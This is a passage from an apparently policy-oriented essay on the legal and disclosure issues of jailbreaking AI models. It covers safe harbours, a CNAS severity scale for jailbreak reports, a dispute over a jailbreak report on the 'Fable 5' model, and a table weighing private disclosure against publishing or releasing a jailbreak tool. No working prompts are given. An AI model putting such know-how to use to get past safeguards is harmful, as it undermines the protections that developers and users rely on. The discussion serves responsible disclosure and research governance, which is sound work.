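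Several risks remain even under a generous safe harbour:

- It does not bind prosecutors, though the company's permission makes a charge of unauthorised access hard to prove.
- It does not bind third parties, such as another customer whose data appears in a test or the owner of a different model that the same method defeats.
- It may cover security flaws but not research on bias, political slant or copied training data.
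- It cannot authorise anyone to create illegal images.

A safe harbour that covers testing but does not address publication also leaves researchers in the same position as Felten in April 2001. He had permission to attack the system, but there was a dispute over whether he could describe how he did it.

### Deciding how serious a jailbreak is

The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models began with a jailbreak report and no agreed way of judging it. Two weeks later the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a procedure in CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA would meet developers every month to compare the state of attacks and defences. They would also receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and decide what to make public. Officials would judge its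 severity on four measures and match their response to the result:

- universality, meaning whether it works for one request, for many on one subject, or for many on different subjects;
- depth, meaning whether it works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself;
- unlocks, meaning how dangerous the material is and whether people could already get it elsewhere;
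- diffusion, meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce the method.

Responses would range from fixing the one flaw to checking users' identities or withdrawing the model. The government could also help likely victims strengthen their systems.

On the public evidence, the Fable 5 report would have scored low on at least two of these measures. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that other models could find the same vulnerabilities. Few people had the method, because the researchers had reported it instead of posting it. Low scores would support a fix and perhaps a warning, not a worldwide licence requirement. Officials may have had evidence they did not publish, but the CNAS procedure would have required them to reproduce the jailbreak before imposing one.

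Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who started Microsoft's programme for rewarding people who report flaws, objected that officials had treated defensive requests as a bypass. People who defend software ask for vulnerabilities in it every day, because they have to find flaws before they can fix them. If a model is meant to help with that work, its safeguards have not failed when it answers such a request, and there is no bypass to rate for severity.

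Her objection is strongest for the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 identified. It is weaker for the one case in which the model wrote code to exploit a flaw, although defenders also write such code to prove that a flaw is real. The four measures cannot settle this because they rest on the assumption that the developer was right to block the request. An official procedure would therefore need to first check what the model was meant to refuse. Without that check, a developer with very strict filters would produce more "jailbreaks" than one with none.

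The proposal also depends on people being willing to report flaws. A researcher may hesitate to tell the government about a flaw if doing so could lead to the withdrawal of a model that she and thousands of others use. A published scale would help because she could estimate the likely response before reporting it.

### Telling the developer, publishing and releasing a tool

Suppose a doctoral student in Ohio, using her own account, finds a way to make a company's hosted model answer almost any forbidden question. In the entries below, she has no dealings with criminals.

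| | Tells the developer | Publishes her findings | Releases a working tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the method | The developer's staff | Readers with the skill to rebuild it | Anyone who downloads it |
| Section 1201's ban on tools | Very unlikely to apply | A paper is hard to treat as a tool, but no court has ruled | Applies if a court treats safeguards as access controls |
| Breach of the company's terms | Her tests may already be one | The same, and a reward programme may forbid publication | The same, and the company has more reason to act |
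| British law, if it applies | Little risk | Low risk if she leaves out usable prompts | Risk if she believes criminal use is likely |
| What others gain | A fix, if the developer makes one | They can check the claim and press for a fix | They can repeat the test on other models |

Reporting to the company first is the safest course, and it counts in a researcher's favour under both permanent exceptions in section 1201. It does not undo a breach of the company's terms, and it gives the company a chance to object before she publishes. She can reduce that risk by reading the company's reporting policy before she starts and checking whether accepting a reward would oblige her to keep quiet.

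Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish. This custom fits jailbreaks imperfectly, because a company may block one set of prompts and leave the underlying weakness in place, whereas a programmer can often repair a faulty line of code completely. A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so telling only one company leaves the others exposed. A researcher should still set a publication date, because developers without a deadline have little reason to hurry. On that date, she might describe the weakness but hold back the details until the developers have had longer to respond.

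Her paper does not need to contain everything she found. Perlmutter's review describes published studies that omit the model's answers, shorten them or print only a few examples. Readers can then judge whether the method works without getting dangerous instructions. But other researchers find it harder to check the success rate, so she might share the full prompts privately with people who have a reason to repeat the work.

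A working tool carries the most legal risk, and its scientific value varies. If the paper claims that a defence fails, other researchers may need the code to test that claim properly. They need it much less if the company has already confirmed the flaw. A researcher could release the parts that measure how often a model refuses and share the successful prompts only with researchers who ask. If she releases everything, the description on the download page matters, because knowingly marketing a tool for circumvention is enough to bring it under the ban on circumvention tools. A title such as "Unlock any chatbot" would therefore be risky, even if she meant it as a joke.
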